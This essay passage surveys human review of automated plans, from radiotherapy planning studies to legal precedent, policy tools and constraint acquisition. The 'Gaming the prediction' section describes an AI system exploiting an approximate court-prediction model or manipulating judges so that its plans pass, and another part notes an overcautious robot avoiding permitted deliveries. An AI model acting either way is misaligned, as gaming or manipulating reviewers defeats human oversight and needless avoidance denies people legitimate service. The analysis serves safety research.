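One oncologist and one physicist scored all the plans again at least a month later. The oncologist gave the same verdict on acceptability 86% of the time, and the physicist about 97%. But the oncologist named the same improvement as before for only 28% of the plans, and the physicist for 46%. This inconsistency is a problem for a refinement loop that derives its constraints from the improvements reviewers name.

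Other studies report similar disagreements:

- Two oncologists ranked three plans for each of 20 patients in *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality*. They gave the same rank to 38 of the 60 plans.
- Four oncologists reviewed machine-generated plans in *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*. They considered 90–95% of the plans acceptable, but two of them almost never preferred these to the manual plans, while the other two often did.
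- Gronberg and colleagues, whose work Cardenas cites, had three physicians identify organs that needed a lower dose. Only one of the three had flagged the organ in 83% of cases.

Cardenas concludes from the last result that automated checks should standardise the review. That would help if the lone objections were mostly matters of taste. But a lone objector may have noticed a real problem that the other two missed, and counting objections is no way to tell a real problem from a matter of taste.

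Asking reviewers whether each edit is necessary or stylistic may help. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access to Cancer* describes a five-point scale that makes this distinction. Only necessary edits should become constraints for everyone. Reviewers who trained in one hospital and have always planned its way may find it difficult to recognise their own habits as style.

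### Choosing a plan for a real patient

Most of these reviewers knew that their verdicts wouldn't affect anybody's treatment. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues compared reviews of that kind with reviews in real care in a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study. *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) describes how the team trained a program on the plans of 99 earlier prostate cancer patients at a Toronto hospital. Oncologists then compared the program's plan for each new case with a human planner's, without knowing which was which, first for 50 patients who had already been treated and then for 50 who were about to start treatment.

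Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results:

| | Patients already treated | Patients about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% |

With about 50 patients in each phase, the fall in acceptability could easily be chance, but the fall in preference is too large for chance to explain as easily. The two phases involved different patients with similar characteristics. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to a change in how the treating physicians perceived the machine plans.

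Tom Purdie, the study's senior author, told Borfitz that when the two plans were similar in quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. The plans were unlabelled, but an experienced oncologist may recognise a familiar style.

His explanation matters for anyone who collects objections to hypothetical plans. If physicians mainly fall back on habit in real care, constraints based on their objections there will forbid good plans for being unfamiliar. But physicians may also look harder when a patient will receive the plan, and notice weaknesses they would otherwise miss. In that case, constraints based on hypothetical reviews will allow plans with those weaknesses.

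The study can't separate these explanations. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the machine plans as quantitatively superior, which seems to favour habit as the explanation. But a physician who refuses a plan for a reason outside the written criteria would also appear to reject the better plan.

The result is also about preference, which is weaker than an objection. An oncologist who picks the human plan may still consider the machine's plan safe. The study therefore gives a good reason to repeat some hypothetical reviews under real conditions, but it doesn't show that people would then refuse many more plans. The same caution applies when people label simulated drives or inspect a safety specification's sample trajectories, because nobody is about to carry out those plans either.

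### Giving reviewers time and something to compare

van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*, describe a department that kept its human review after it adopted automated planning. Over 28 months, the Dutch hospital used the system to plan treatment for 78 patients with throat cancer. A neural network predicted a suitable dose, and an optimizer turned the prediction into a plan that the machine could deliver. A human planner then spent about two hours adjusting the plan. Finally, an oncologist, a physicist and a planner went through the scan slice by slice.

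The team accepted all 78 finished plans. This doesn't rule out objections, since the planner had already spent two hours removing weaknesses. The paper doesn't report whether the team sent any plans back at the meeting before accepting them.

In ten of the 78 plans, coverage of a target was between 97.5% and 97.9%, just short of the written goal of 98%. The Dutch team accepted all ten, though a program that treated every goal as absolute would have blocked them. Similarly, the oncologists in the cervical cancer study accepted two plans that exceeded the bowel limit because of the patients' anatomy. Physicians therefore use their discretion to accept some plans that miss the limits, as well as to refuse some that meet them.

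The staff could also decline to use the system at all. They planned four patients' treatments by hand because of anatomical difficulties, such as dental fillings.

This much attention was possible partly because the department had fewer than three such plans a month, whereas a hospital robot might make that many trips in an hour. For every fifth patient, a planner also made a full manual plan for comparison, which gave reviewers some evidence of what the automated plan might have missed. Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest making this comparison less often, perhaps for every tenth patient, as staff come to trust the system.

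Automation can make it easier to refuse a plan. Wang and colleagues point out that several rounds of revision can take days, during which the patient's anatomy may change, which gives an oncologist a reason to accept a mediocre plan. In the Toronto study, the machine process took a median of 47 hours instead of 118. If a second plan comes quickly, sending back the first delays the patient's treatment less. But this helps only if staff can change the result. In a survey that Harms cites, 62% of dosimetrists said automated plans were less useful because they were hard to modify.

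Physicians may also keep using their veto because they are responsible for the patient. Harms argues from experience that people inspect a plan more closely when they have to work on it, and that automation makes it easy to blame the algorithm for a mistake. The Toronto result is compatible with this argument, since physicians chose differently once their choice would affect a patient, but McIntosh and colleagues didn't test responsibility separately.

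### When the reviewer misses the problem

A reviewer who can refuse a plan may still approve a bad one. Court and colleagues tested this by giving five physicists 20 automatically generated prostate plans, five of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the five had the wrong prescribed dose. Others had a 3 mm margin all around the target, although the instructions required 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere.

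The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. They did much worse with margins. Two didn't comment on margins at all, and the other three found every margin error but also flagged most of the correct plans.

The numerical constraints did not catch the error because the program had checked the dose against a target with the wrong margin. When measured against the correct target, the median dose that reached 98% of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

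Physicists said that margins were hard to measure by hand in three dimensions. Adding a reference outline didn't help, partly because different programs draw slightly different margins. Court and colleagues recommend default margins and a warning when someone changes them. Margin errors are good candidates for an automatic check because reviewers can't reliably see them.

Training also matters. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues found that the staff who approved the organ outlines caught no errors at that step. These staff had no training in checking outlines.

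These results show that reviewers overlook errors, but not that they defer to a machine. Deference, or automation bias, means giving up one's own correct judgment because a computer gave a different answer. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians did this in 6% of cases. The rate could be quite different for treatment plans, and the Toronto physicians became less willing to choose the machine's plan when treating real patients. None of these radiotherapy studies measured how often an oncologist approves an automated plan that they would have refused from a colleague.

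### Reducing the physician to the written criteria

A human reviewer can also be limited to checks that a program could do. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model planner on 41 patients with brain tumours. One physicist reviewed every plan under a protocol that required accepting any plan that met all the numerical criteria. If a plan didn't fit the radiation closely enough to the tumour, the physicist sent it back with the same request for a better fit each time.

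The plans improved after that request, so the system could act on a standard complaint. But a program could have made the physicist's decisions, so the study can't show what the system would do if a physician disliked a plan that met all the criteria.

*Proposal and Evaluation of a Physician-Free, Real-Time On-Table Adaptive Radiotherapy (PF-ROAR) Workflow* proposes removing the physician from most reviews. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff revise the plan while the patient is lying on the treatment table, so waiting for a physician keeps the patient there longer. Other staff would outline the organs, and a physician would see the new plan only if it failed the written constraints.

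In the test, 8 of 80 such plans failed and would have gone to a physician. The researchers also checked the doses against a more authoritative set of outlines, and 7 of the 80 plans failed, all because part of the bowel received too much radiation. If any of those seven had passed the check against the staff's own outlines, the patient would have been treated without a physician seeing the plan.

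## Courts as a model: objections that become precedents

A radiation oncologist's refusal of a plan applies to one patient, but when a judge in a common-law country such as England or the United States rules against something, the ruling becomes a precedent that also affects how later judges decide similar cases. A later judge can still find that a new case is different and deserves another answer. Some researchers want to guide AI systems in this way, with past decisions supplementing or replacing a written specification.

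### Following a ruling or distinguishing it

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a simplified account of how judges decide cases. A judge starts with statutes and constitutions, then looks for a pattern in earlier decisions. If several readings fit the pattern equally well, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. She then gives her reasons, which later judges can use along with the facts of her case.

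Suppose a judge rules against the hospital delivery robot's 3 a.m. linen trip because it woke twelve patients. The next case concerns a robot that carried urgent blood through the same ward. The second judge can follow the first ruling or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result, in this case that a patient might have bled to death. The first judge did not have to define "urgent", because the exception could wait until a case required it.

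This freedom has limits, because precedent would mean little if judges never had to follow decisions they disagreed with. A later court also can't narrow an earlier ruling in a way that implies the first case was wrongly decided, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. The second judge therefore can't limit the rule to robots that wake more than twelve patients, because the linen robot woke exactly twelve. Ripple-down rules protect stored cases in a similar way.

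A judge who distinguishes a case from a precedent has to say how the two differ, but the night nurse can use her informal veto without doing so.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that no amount of careful drafting removes the need for decisions about unclear cases. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park, for example, clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general rules "open texture". A rule has a core of clear cases, surrounded by cases where people who understand every word can still disagree.

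Hart gave two reasons for this, which Caputo quotes: our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who write the rule can't foresee everything somebody might bring into the park, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. They wanted a quiet park, but until the toy car turns up, nobody has asked how much quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment. A court that settles the question is partly making a decision the rule's writers never made.

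The second reason complicates the refinement loop. If Hart is right, the nurse may have to decide on the spot when an engineer asks her about a beeping robot, and she could reasonably decide differently. The engineer, however, may assume she already has an answer and only needs help expressing it.

An engineer could avoid the unclear cases by redefining "vehicle" as anything with wheels and a motor above a certain power. The rule would then clearly cover or not cover every object, but it would keep ambulances out of the park. Hart warned that this kind of precision settles questions before anyone knows what the cases will be. The rule can also go wrong in clear cases. Lon Fuller, one of Hart's critics, asked about a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule probably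 didn't want to keep it out.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzes the same choice as an economist. In his terms, a rule's content is set before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it. "No driving above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "no driving at an excessive speed" is a standard.

He separates the question of when to decide from the question of how detailed a rule should be. A rule can be crude or elaborate, so the faults of a crude rule don't show that deciding in advance was a mistake. For instance, the night ban on robots wrongly stops urgent blood deliveries, but a night ban with an exception for blood would still be a rule decided in advance.

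A rule usually costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time somebody has to interpret it. Rules therefore pay when similar cases are frequent, because the authors do the work once and everybody else saves effort on every case. If a rule costs W to write and saves s per case, it pays for itself after

n = W / s

cases. Suppose a hospital needs 40 hours to write a rule for robot trips. Checking a trip against the rule takes one minute, and judging it from scratch takes ten. The rule saves nine minutes a trip and pays for itself after about 267 trips, or two weeks at 20 trips a night. (This ignores the cost of wrong answers, which could easily matter more than staff time.)

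Rules for rare situations would have to cover many cases that never occur. Precedent offers a middle course, because the first court to apply a standard works out what it requires and later courts can reuse the result. The law then becomes more definite where cases are common and stays open where they are rare.

By this reasoning, a hospital should write rules for the robot's nightly routine and judge unusual plans by a standard. But people decide what a standard requires in a given case only after the act, and a planner has to determine whether a plan is acceptable before it acts.

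### Predicting what a court would decide

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) proposes that AI systems predict the court's answer. The paper covers negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right to life, the right to property and the right not to be tortured. It leaves out positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as education, because countries disagree more about them and because it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide pensions.

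An international convention would list the protected rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky don't try to turn each right into a formal constraint. They say that a behaviour, whether actual or hypothetical, respects human rights if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. An AI system would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. It draws up a plan and describes it, with the relevant circumstances, to a model trained to predict rulings.
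2. The model estimates how likely the plan is to violate a right, and how serious the violation would be.
3. The system discards the plan if the risk is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it subtracts a penalty in proportion to the risk.
4. If the system is unsure, it chooses a plan that is more clearly permissible, does nothing if that is safe, or asks a human.

The threshold has to be above zero, because almost every action carries some risk. As an imperfect guide to what people accept, the paper cites about 1.3 traffic deaths a year for every 10,000 registered vehicles in the United States. It suggests that advanced AI systems might achieve far lower rates.

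They also suggest how large the penalty should be. If R is the most reward that the system could earn from its task, the penalty for a violation is

R / p

The paper describes p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula makes sense only if p is the highest chance of a violation that people will tolerate. If the maximum reward is 100 and the tolerated chance is 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a 1 in 500 chance of a violation then loses 200 points on average, which is more than the maximum reward, so the system does better by doing nothing. If p were instead a 99.9% chance of respecting the right, the penalty would be only about 100, and a plan with a 50% chance of violating the right could still come out about 50 points ahead.

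Either way, the reward needs an upper limit, or a plan with a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open whether every task can have such a limit.

The prediction model would learn partly from existing law, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and partly from people's verdicts on hypothetical behaviour, much as ReQueST does with simulated clips. The authors gave the language model GPT-3 an invented plan in which a recommender system promotes conspiracy videos because people who believe them click more predictably, and it answered that the plan violated freedom of thought. They present this as an illustration and give no error rate for such predictions.

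### Where the veto sits

Bajgar and Horenovsky expect AI systems to need the court "only in a small minority of cases". Private firms would supply most of the training data and advice, just as companies today usually ask a lawyer rather than a court whether something is legal. A case would reach the court after someone was harmed, or when parties disagreed. The court could also give advisory opinions when the public interest or the uncertainty was great enough.

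The paper doesn't include an estimate of how small the minority would be, but the court could hardly review more than a small fraction of the plans. Ten hospital robots each making 17 trips a day would make about 62,000 trips a year, roughly the total number of human rights judgments mentioned in the paper.

When the court does hear a case, it has more freedom than the verifier in Guaranteed Safe AI. It can refuse a plan that resembles earlier lawful ones if it can base the refusal on a protected right. This preserves part of the informal veto, but only the prediction model checks ordinary plans. If the model passes a bad plan with high confidence, nobody sees it before the robot acts. People can refuse individual plans in advance mainly when the system has low confidence and refers them for review, so that veto depends on the system having low confidence when its predictions may be wrong.

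The nurse would also need a court other than a human rights court. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that some undesirable behaviour does not violate human rights, and a robot that beeps outside a ward is probably an example. They suggest adding other protections for such cases, but somebody would still have to specify them.

### Keeping past decisions as the specification

A more local system could use the community's own decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) objects that developers give AI systems principles such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios to explain them, whereas law has a large stock of cases and institutions for applying them.

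Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose building a stock of cases for AI. They began with 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about legal problems. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts affected their judgment. For the game company, the facts that mattered included whether any players were children and whether advertisers also collected data.

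A language model then varied one fact at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public would rate possible answers to each version, and an AI system could use the rated cases as precedents. This is a good way to find out which facts matter, because if the ratings differ between two versions, the changed fact is probably the reason. But the paper only describes the process and doesn't test whether AI systems give better answers with these precedents. The researchers also hadn't yet found a way to tell when they had collected enough judgments.

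Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared judging by precedent with judging by written rules. Their participants judged whether moderators should keep or remove comments on the discussion site Reddit, or rated how toxic social media posts were. Some worked from written guidelines, while others saw 15 past decisions on similar posts and marked which ones applied to the new post. The marked decisions then determined the verdict. The researchers also had language models do both versions.

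The table shows how many percentage points more accurate verdicts were with precedents than with guidelines. A verdict counted as accurate if it matched the one the community or group had given.

| Group whose decisions were the target | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |
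| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but their exact size is uncertain because there were only 95 people across five groups. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less in AmItheAsshole because its moderators are lenient even about doubtful posts.

The researchers also asked participants for a final verdict, which could depart from the precedents they had marked. In the four groups with clear gains, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. In AmItheAsshole, they were 20 points more accurate. So precedents mostly helped when they were binding, which seems to count against letting a reviewer overrule them. But the study treated the community's original decision as correct, so a verdict that departed from it counted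 as wrong even if the participant had a good reason. The study therefore can't show how often an informal veto would improve on past practice.

### Revising a written policy against cases

A community may still want a policy that people can read. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website of the same name built for this purpose. Users vote on whether a particular case should be allowed, whatever the policy says, and separately label whether the current policy allows it. If the majority vote and the label disagree, a yellow alert suggests editing the policy.

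In one example from the study, students wrote rules for using AI in their course. A draft let them use AI to brainstorm project ideas, provided the ideas ultimately came from the students. Someone added a case they thought the draft would forbid but a good policy should allow, and others agreed. The alert appeared, a student rewrote the policy, and the new version eventually won majority support.

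That case was a false exclusion. PolicyCraft can reveal false exclusions as well as false admissions, because anybody can add a case that the policy forbids.

Kuo and colleagues tried the system with 68 students in two university classes for three days. Half of each class used PolicyCraft, and the rest used a version without the features for handling cases. A policy had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of participants. In the first class, 14 of 19 policies written with PolicyCraft had majority support, compared with 7 of 31 in the other group. In the second class, 8 of 11 policies written with PolicyCraft had it, compared with 7 of 19.

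In the second class, the two groups therefore ended up with almost the same number of well-supported policies, and the main difference was that PolicyCraft users wrote fewer unpopular ones. PolicyCraft users also had AI assistants that the other group lacked, which may explain part of the result. Students from outside the classes saw no significant difference in quality, and one thought a set of PolicyCraft policies was so comprehensive that people might lose track of what was allowed. One instructor wanted to combine several overlapping policies. Nobody tested whether applying the finished policies to new cases gave the right answers.

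*Botender* (2025) applies a similar idea to the instructions a community writes for an AI agent. A program generates cases that expose common faults, such as ambiguous wording, and most participants found these cases helpful for revising the instructions together. Its designers suggest that future versions also look for cases at the edge of what a community accepts. Those would probably help the nurse most, since her clear objections are the easiest to write down.

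### Gaming the prediction

A model of the court's rulings is an approximation, so a planner may find plans that the model classifies as acceptable but the court would refuse. An AI system could also make its plans acceptable by manipulating the judges, since Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition counts a plan as acceptable whenever the judges would accept it. They call this one of the main open challenges for their proposal.

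Part of their answer is to train the system on its reward and penalty together. If a separate module blocked plans, the rest of the system would have an incentive to get round it. Joint training removes that division, but the penalty is still an estimate, and a planner that maximises the total will tend to favour plans whose risk is underestimated.

The court could also revise its judgments later, when it has better AI tools and can see more of the consequences. A system that deceives the judges today would later face a heavier penalty. This helps only if designers can make the system take into account a penalty that may come years later, and if the system can't also influence the later court.

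A third suggestion is to carry out only some plans, chosen at random. The system first describes what it predicts each plan would do. If the plan is carried out, people check the description against what happened. Otherwise, a later court, which the plan has had no chance to influence, judges the plan from its description. Because the system can't predict which descriptions people will check, it has a reason to describe all its plans honestly. But the check covers only consequences that somebody notices.

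### Rulings that arrive after the harm

Courts mostly hear cases after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable for a noisy hospital robot, because the hospital can change its route the next night, but a catastrophe might leave nobody to bring a case.

Bajgar and Horenovsky mainly reply that their court can judge hypothetical behaviour. They expect an AI court to need more advisory opinions than the few the European Court of Human Rights already gives, because few disputes would reach an AI court. Someone still has to think of the hypothetical plan and ask the court about it. The experts in Feng and colleagues' workshops could supply the facts to vary, and a language model could write the variations, but the variations would start from situations that people have already imagined.

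A court of this kind would also hear little about plans that AI systems wrongly avoid. A robot that never delivers blood at night interferes with nobody, so in most cases it violates no negative right and nobody has grounds to bring a case. Bajgar and Horenovsky also want uncertain systems to prefer stricter interpretations of rights and to avoid anything that any court in the international system might condemn, which makes wrongful avoidance more likely. The second judge in the blood case could distinguish the linen ruling only because a robot had already made the trip. A more cautious robot would have stayed in its bay, and the linen ruling would have continued to block blood deliveries. Advisory opinions could correct this too, if hospitals asked about the plans their robots had discarded.

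### Refusals without reasons

Judges can apply earlier rulings fairly consistently because other judges have explained the reasons for them. If the nurse says only "no", the next reviewer can't tell whether she objected to the hour, the ward or the robot, and may treat a similar plan differently.

Chen and Zhang's results suggest that reasons aren't always necessary. Their participants recorded whether a past decision applied to the new post, but not why, and they still did better than people with written guidelines in four groups out of five. But the participants had 15 similar decisions to compare, far more than a ward with three refusals on file could provide. The software also chose those 15 by the similarity of their wording. For a robot that beeps outside Ward 5 at night, such a search might well rank daytime trips to Ward 5 above the nurse's refusal on Ward 4.

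The hospital could require a reason for every refusal, as a court does. PolicyCraft prompts users for a brief reason when they add a case and vote on it, and in Mandel and colleagues' study, workers seemed to judge hints more accurately when they had to explain each approval. But the nurse could then no longer refuse a plan based on a judgment she can't put into words. As a compromise, an unexplained refusal could stop the plan she is reviewing, but would constrain later plans only once several refusals share a feature that somebody can name.

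## What it shows when reviewers stop objecting

The night nurse will probably refuse fewer plans as the specification grows, and at some point the hospital will want to stop showing her every one. Her silence could have any of four causes:

1. The specification is right, so the planner no longer proposes anything she would refuse.
2. Some bad plans still satisfy the specification, but they are so rare that she hasn't seen one.
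3. She has seen bad plans and couldn't tell that they were bad.
4. She is tired of reviewing, and approves plans that she would have refused in the first week.

Only the first is a good reason to stop objecting. All four produce the same long run of approvals, so the hospital needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### A procedure that can prove it has finished

In constraint acquisition, a program learns constraints from somebody who can recognise a good solution but can't write the constraints down. Work on this began in the early 2000s, according to *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026). In the active form, the program picks examples and asks the user about each one. This process can end with a proof that there is nothing left to learn, unlike the nurse's loop.

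Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, describe a program of this kind called QuAcq2. It starts with a list of every constraint it could write using a few relations, such as "equals" and "is less than". It assumes that some subset of this list is the specification the user has in mind. Then it repeats these steps:

1. It generates an example that satisfies everything learned so far but breaks at least one remaining candidate.
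2. The user says whether the example is acceptable.
3. After a "yes", the program deletes every candidate that the example breaks, since a real constraint would have ruled the example out.
4. After a "no", it asks about smaller parts of the example to find which variables are at fault, and then which relation between them. It adds that constraint to the specification.

When no possible example meets the condition in step 1, the remaining candidates would make no difference, and the program has converged.

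Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2026), in *Machine Learning-Guided Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, illustrate the end of the process with a four-by-four Sudoku. The program has learned all the real rules, but its list of candidate rules still includes "the top-left number is larger than the bottom-right one". It shows the user a correct grid that breaks this candidate. The user accepts the grid, so the program deletes the candidate.

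Each approval therefore rules out at least one candidate, so forty approvals rule out at least forty, whereas forty approvals from the nurse might all concern much the same trip. The program also adds a constraint only after the user's answers have singled it out, so correct answers never produce a false exclusion.

The drawback is the number of questions. Bessiere and colleagues report these averages over ten runs:

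| Problem | Candidate constraints | Constraints in the target | Questions before convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdey, a puzzle about four families' shopping | 396 | 27 | 179 |
| Zebra, a puzzle about five neighbours | 2,700 | 64 | 561 |
| Assigning radio frequencies | 12,250 | 125 | 1,168 |
| Sudoku | 19,440 | 810 | 6,942 |

If each answer took ten seconds, answering the questions for the Sudoku would take more than 19 hours. Better questioning can reduce the number of questions only to a limited extent. Bessiere and colleagues prove that, for most constraint languages built from "equals", "differs from" and "is greater than", the worst-case number of questions grows with the square of the number of variables.

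Telling the program some constraints in advance greatly reduces the number of questions it asks. For a Sudoku with irregular blocks, giving it the row and column rules cut the number from 6,880 to 1,715. In *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), Tsouros, Berden and Guns had the program start with a few variables, add the rest one at a time, and estimate which candidate constraints were likely to be real. Together, these changes cut the number for a similar puzzle from 6,458 to 3,963. Their 2026 version needs up to 75% fewer questions than earlier methods, but they still describe current systems as prohibitively demanding for human users.

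A program can also have the right answer without being able to prove it. An early version of QuAcq2 found the right Sudoku constraints after about 6,850 questions, then spent an hour looking for another example and ran out of time. A user couldn't distinguish this from running out of time with a constraint still missing. Another method of generating questions had such short time limits that the program proved it had converged in only 32% of cases. In the rest, the objections ended because the program stopped generating questions for the user to answer.

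### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the right specification is in the list of candidates. The first version of QuAcq didn't make this assumption. When the list lacked a constraint it needed, the program either learned the wrong specification or "collapsed", meaning that no remaining candidate could explain the user's answers. QuAcq2 never collapses, because Bessiere and colleagues now define the problem so that the right specification is always in the list. This makes the theory cleaner, but users can no longer learn from a collapse that something is missing.

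Suppose the hospital's list covers wards, hours and noise levels but not repetition. The program shows the nurse a plan in which a robot waits outside Ward 4 at 38 decibels, but the description omits that it beeps for ten minutes. The nurse approves, and the program deletes every candidate specification that would have kept the robot away from the door. It can then converge on one that allows the beeping.

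*Active Constraint Acquisition Using Large Language Models* (Mechqrane and Bessiere, 2026) describes a scheme that needs no list. It records forbidden combinations of values, so it can represent any specification that the variables allow. But it can't prove that it has finished until a reviewer has approved every acceptable solution, and there can be very many. Someone also still has to include beeping as a variable.

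The proof assumes correct answers too. One mistaken "yes" can delete a real constraint for good, and a mistaken "no" can make the program learn a constraint that nobody wants. If a person answers correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting through the Zebra puzzle's 561 questions without a mistake is about 57%. For the Sudoku it is about 0.1%. (Some mistakes are harmless, because other constraints may cover the one that the program deleted.)

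Tsouros et al. called uncertainty and errors in users' answers a significant issue that the field hadn't addressed (*Omissions in Constraint Acquisition*). In 2026, Tsouros, Berden and Guns still assume that every answer is right, because interactive methods can't handle errors. Programs that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples handle errors better. Prestwich reports a statistical method that learns the right constraints even when many of the labels are wrong (*Robust Constraint Acquisition by Sequential Analysis*).

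A small fixed set of examples can also produce false rules. In *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025) started by giving a program five valid solutions to each of five problems and having it look for patterns. The program found the real rules along with some coincidences. For example, if the numbers on the diagonal of every sample Sudoku happen to be different, the program may infer that they always must be.

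One of the problems was assigning nurses to shifts. One version of the program kept all the patterns it had found and asked 189 questions about simpler constraints. The researchers sampled 100 of the schedules that the resulting specification allowed, and all were valid, but the specification accepted only 33% of the valid schedules. A version that also asked about the patterns needed 275 questions and accepted all the sampled valid schedules.

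The first version excluded two thirds of the good schedules, but a reviewer who saw only its schedules would never have objected to one. Acceptance in ReSHAPE likewise levelled off while the specification still excluded plans the traveller wanted.

### Three hundred plans without an objection

The nurse won't answer thousands of questions, and nobody has a complete list of candidates for a hospital at night. The hospital can still use statistics to put an upper bound on how common bad plans are.

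Suppose she reviews 300 plans and approves them all. If a share p of the plans is bad, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true objection rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no objections to 300 plans would be about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate. For n plans without an objection, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 such plans would lower it to 0.1%.

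The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- The reviewed plans are an independent random sample of the plans that the robot will carry out. Three hundred versions of the same linen trip count for little more than one.
- The planner, the specification and the hospital stay the same afterwards.
- The nurse recognises every bad plan she sees.
- The hospital decides on 300 reviews in advance and doesn't keep trying until a version passes.

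The last condition conflicts with the refinement loop. Suppose the hospital adds a constraint after each objection, restarts the count, and stops as soon as a version gets 300 plans in a row without an objection. A version with a 1% rate of bad plans has about a 5% chance of passing. If the hospital tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. It is safer to finish revising and then test the final version once on new plans.

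### Faults the nurse can't see and reviews she is too tired to do

The condition about recognising bad plans often fails. If the nurse notices only a share d of them, the bound becomes

3 / (n × d)

If a reviewer notices half of the bad plans, 300 reviews without an objection are still consistent with up to 2% of plans being bad, and if she notices none, the reviews provide no evidence. Two of the five physicists in Court and colleagues' study never commented on the margins around the target, so their lack of objections would not have shown that the margins were acceptable, however many plans they reviewed.

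The hospital can estimate d by mixing in plans it knows are bad, as Court and colleagues did. These plans also help distinguish a reviewer who can't see a fault from one who is tired. If the nurse misses a planted fault at the start of a session, she probably can't recognise it from what the screen shows. If she catches such faults at the start but misses them an hour later, she needs a break.

Tiredness matters because it reduces the value of the later reviews. Suppose she catches every bad plan among the first 100, half of those among the next 100, and a tenth among the last 100. Her 300 approvals are then worth about 160 careful ones, and the bound rises to 1.9%. (The numbers are invented, but the hospital could replace them with results from planted plans.)

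Showing a reviewer the same plan twice is another check, but it can make the problem worse. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) considers two kinds of unreliable user. One ignores some questions or doesn't know the answer. The other misunderstands some questions, or gets annoyed and deliberately answers some wrongly. The paper assumes users would give the same answer if asked again, partly because repeated questions are likely to annoy people.

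Planted plans are also limited because they can only test for faults somebody has thought of. A good score on noise and blocked doors doesn't show that the nurse would notice a danger nobody has imagined.

### A planner that picks the best of many plans

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can get a misleading result if she sees ordinary plans and the robot carries out exceptional ones. Suppose the nurse has reviewed a random sample of permitted plans, of which 1% are bad. In operation, the planner draws k plans in the same way and carries out the one with the highest score, such as the fastest. The chance that at least one of the k plans is bad is

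1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If bad plans always score higher than good ones, this is also the chance that the planner picks a bad plan.

| Plans the planner compares | Highest chance that its choice is bad, if 1% of plans are bad | Clean reviews needed to bring this down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 300 |
| 10 | about 10% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | about 300,000 |

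This is the worst case. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether the plan is bad, the chance of choosing a bad one stays at 1% however many plans the planner compares, and it falls if bad plans tend to score poorly. But we should expect some bad plans to score well, because consideration for patients usually takes time, and a plan that ignores an unwritten requirement saves that time. For example, a robot that cuts through a quiet ward arrives sooner than one that goes around it.

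The hospital can avoid most of the extra reviewing by showing the nurse the plans that the planner picks. If she approves 300 of those, the 1% bound applies to them directly, however score relates to quality. The bound holds only while the planner compares the same number of plans for each choice. If it compared ten during the review and a faster computer later lets it compare 100, each new choice is the highest-scoring of ten plans it would have picked before. The chance that the choice is bad can then reach about 10% again, even though the specification hasn't changed.

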